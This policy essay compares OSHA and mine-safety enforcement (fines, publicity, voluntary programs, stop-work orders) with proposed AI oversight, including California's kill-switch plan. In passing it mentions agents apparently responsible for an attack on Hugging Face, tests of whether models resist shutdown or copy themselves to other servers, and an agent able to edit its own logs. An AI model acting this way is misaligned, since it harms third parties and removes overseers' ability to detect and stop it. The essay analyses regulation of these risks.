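| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it at $47 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA, serious violation | $16,550 | 11 seconds |
| OSHA, willful or repeated violation | $165,514 | Just under 2 minutes |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 11 minutes, then 34 minutes |
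| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |

Only the European maximum penalty rises with a company's turnover. It is based on turnover from the previous financial year, so a developer whose revenue is growing quickly would face a lower maximum than the table suggests. That maximum could still be hundreds of millions of dollars, which is large enough to matter to a company.

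The total fine possible under the American limits depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If a developer let an agent run for 100 days without a required review, a court might find one violation or 100. At $1 million each, 100 violations would cost $100 million, or about 19 hours of revenue. BP's fines grew large because OSHA counted each faulty item separately, so an AI law should state whether each day, each system or each training run is a separate violation.

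### Naming the company

Publicity may worry an employer more than a fine does. In 2009, most of OSHA's regional offices began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when a penalty reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to measure how the press releases affected other employers. Workplaces fined just above the cutoff are probably much like those fined just below it, except that OSHA was much more likely to issue press releases about them. Johnson therefore compared what happened afterward near each group, at other workplaces in the same industry.

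After an OSHA press release, workplaces within five kilometers had 73 percent fewer violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The effect weakened with distance but was measurable up to 50 kilometers away, and injuries also fell. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that an ordinary inspection, by comparison, reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

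The cutoff makes this study fairly convincing. However, Johnson could count violations only at workplaces that OSHA later inspected, and publicity might have changed which workplaces those were, for instance by prompting more complaints. Johnson's online appendix deals with this problem formally. The figure of 210 also doesn't mean that press releases could replace inspections, because OSHA needs inspections to find the violations, and newspapers might lose interest if the releases became routine.

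Publicity seems to work mainly by giving workers something to bargain with. Workplaces improved where unions were strong, but not where they were weak. The effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers, according to slides by Johnson (2022). Publicity may also work through customers. Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after an OSHA press release described widespread violations there.

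The effect might be smaller at frontier developers, which are in the news every day. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's customers and employees would have learned little new from a press release announcing a fine. A release would matter more if it revealed something new, such as that a developer had skipped the risk assessment for an internal agent. The industry is so small that every other developer would probably read it, and AI researchers are scarce enough to pressure an employer without a union. But those researchers would have to care about the violation, and Johnson's evidence comes from much more ordinary workplaces.

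California has largely given up this tool for incidents because SB 53 keeps the reports confidential, though that confidentiality may encourage companies to report more. The state could still name a company after confirming a violation, without publishing the report that led to it.

### Helping companies comply

Keeling wants OSHA to rely less on policing. He believes about 95 percent of employers want to protect their workers, and he told safety professionals in June 2026 that OSHA should stop trying to be "the cops in the space". He said doubling or tripling the number of inspectors was not the answer. In March, the agency launched OSHA Cares, an initiative to help employers meet safety requirements (OSHA (2026)). It is also giving local officials more freedom to let companies spend money on safety improvements instead of fines.

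A fine of $20,000 or $30,000 can threaten a small family business, as Keeling points out, and the same money might pay for equipment that prevents an injury. This is a good argument against such fines, but Keeling goes too far when he says that policing doesn't work. The randomized studies found that inspections reduce injuries.

Cooperation may also depend on the threat of punishment. In Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026*, Alana Genderson, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, said that OSHA was "not dropping the stick just because they've added more carrots". The article notes that employers who fear fines are more likely to ask for help with compliance.

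OSHA has run its best-known cooperative scheme, the Voluntary Protection Programs, since 1982. An employer applies, describes its safety system and opens the site to a review team that normally stays about four days. A site that passes is exempt from programmed inspections, although OSHA can still inspect it after an accident or complaint. OSHA reviews sites at the top level every three to five years. Employees of other companies in the scheme can volunteer for the review teams once OSHA has trained them.

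Early evidence for the programs was favorable but limited. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited nine worksites where employers and employees said injuries had fallen and relations with OSHA had improved, according to EHS Today. Accounts from nine sites don't establish that the programs caused the improvement. Sites also need a low injury rate to join, so members' low rates may mean only that safe companies sign up.

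GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) was much more critical. The number of sites had grown from 1,039 to 2,174 in five years, partly because OSHA had emphasized growth. OSHA had never properly measured whether membership reduced injuries, and a study it commissioned was unreliable because of design flaws and a low response rate. GAO also checked the program files of 30 sites where someone had died and found no record that the program's staff had followed up on any of the deaths. Inspectors had found seven serious violations related to the death at one of these sites.

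Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 236 of 1,834 sites, or 13 percent, should have raised concern. Of these, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average, and OSHA had cited the other 79 for serious, willful or repeated violations. Most of the 236 stayed in the program. Under OSHA's policy, a site with a high injury rate could remain for up to six years. The rates were also unreliable. In a sample of 63 site reviews, 38 gave rates that differed by more than 50 percent from those in the employers' own annual reports.

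OSHA replied that injury rates are only one measure of safety and that the vast majority of sites were exemplary. This may be true, since 87 percent of the sites had neither problem. But a site that gets worse after passing a review may keep its exemption from programmed inspections for years. OSHA has since revised the scheme to require sites to adopt seven core elements of a safety system from June 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026). It is too early to tell whether this makes them safer.

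Exempting good employers lets OSHA send its few inspectors elsewhere. A regulator with five AI developers to watch would save little by exempting one, and would leave a fifth of the industry uninspected.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises from AI developers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is not legally enforceable, though NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

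The accord has some advantages over a law. It covered six of the most important companies at once, without waiting for Congress or 50 state legislatures. It also gives employees and journalists a public promise to hold the companies to. A company that broke the promise while claiming in its advertising to keep it might be sued for deceiving consumers, a claim that is part of California's case against OpenAI.

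But the accord is weaker than OSHA's voluntary scheme. OSHA inspects a site before admitting it and can expel it later, and every member remains subject to the Act. A company that quietly dropped the accord's controls would break no federal rule on internal AI use, because there is none. The argument for cooperation in AI is therefore more convincing when companies also have binding duties, as they would under the proposals for management-based regulation or a compulsory industry body.

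### Stopping the work

Some hazards are too dangerous to leave in place while a company negotiates or appeals. But an OSHA inspector who sees workers in a trench that is about to collapse cannot order them out. The inspector can warn them and ask the employer to act. If the employer refuses, the Labor Department has to ask a federal court for an order. A judge can issue a temporary order lasting up to five days without first hearing from the employer.

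Less urgent hazards can go uncorrected for years. An employer that contests a citation in good faith does not have to correct the hazard until the Review Commission issues a final order. According to the Department of Labor, OSHA cited BP for 439 new violations in October 2009, and a July 2012 settlement gave the company until the end of that year to finish correcting the ones it covered. An AI developer with the same right could keep using an unsafe agent throughout the appeal and might replace it with a newer one before the case ended.

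Mine inspectors have much stronger powers. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to fix it. The order stands until an inspector finds that the danger is gone, and the operator can challenge it after it is issued. An inspector can also order people out when an operator has failed to correct an ordinary violation by the deadline. Section 6325 of California's Labor Code gives the state's workplace inspectors a similar emergency power to prohibit the use of a machine that is an imminent hazard to employees.

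California has no such power over AI models, but Governor Newsom now wants it. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to be able to shut down their models. After the summer's attacks, he asked state agencies how to require such a "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The resulting proposal would let officials order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control, UA.News reports. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Afterward, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

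Developers would remain responsible for containing their own systems. The state would step in only if a developer refused to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, or was unable to, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Developers would work with their cloud providers to prepare procedures for stopping training runs, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent experts would regularly test these procedures, including by checking whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

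The federal law proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would also let officials act first, but it divides the burden in court differently:

| | Who can stop the work | What a court does |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA | A federal judge, at the Labor Department's request | Must approve the order first |
| Mine safety | The inspector | Can review the order later |
| ARI's proposed federal law | Senior officials | Must extend the order, or it lapses after 72 hours |
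| California's proposal | State officials | Can suspend the order if the developer asks |

ARI's version protects a developer better against a mistaken order, because the government has to justify any halt longer than three days. California's version is safer if officials are right but need more than three days to gather technical evidence. Under either version, the judge would have to decide quickly about a system few people outside the company understand.

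A shutdown order would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because even OpenAI, by its own account, did not know at the time that its agents were responsible. California could at most have stopped similar tests afterward, until OpenAI fixed the environment. An emergency power is useful only if someone notices the emergency in time, so it depends on the monitoring, employee reports and inspections that a regulator would need anyway.

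### Why delay may cost more than a fine

A delay can cost a developer far more than a fine. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent (an invented figure) and an order to stop work delays it by a week. With annual revenue of $47 billion, the company would lose about $90 million, or 90 times the $1 million fine. Even a 1-in-50 chance of such an order would cost it more, on average, than a guaranteed fine of that size. Its competitors would also have another week to catch up.

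The loss could be smaller if customers waited, or if the order affected an agent that contributed little to the new model. But stopping an internal system can be expensive even though no customer uses it, because developers increasingly rely on such systems to build their next product.

A mistaken order would be just as expensive. Officials might hesitate to use the power if an error could cost a company $90 million, and developers would have a stronger reason to hide problems that might lead to an order. Narrow orders would reduce both risks. A mine inspector can clear one tunnel without closing the mine. Similarly, an AI regulator could cut off an agent's internet access while the rest of the company kept working.

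California's proposal leaves a wide gap between a fine and an emergency shutdown. An agent that can edit its own logs is a serious weakness but probably not an imminent catastrophe, so the state could not order a halt. It could only fine the company at most 11 minutes' revenue, and only if the company had broken a rule. The Governor also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, but that would fill only part of the gap. A ballot initiative described by California's Legislative Analyst's Office would go further. It would let a new commission delay some expansions of a system's abilities and issue emergency orders, and it would allow criminal penalties.

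The mine inspectors' power to act on missed deadlines would fit the log problem better. A regulator could give the developer five days to lock the logs, then suspend the agent if the developer missed the deadline. Locking the logs in time would avoid any delay and would probably cost the developer far less than losing the agent for a week.
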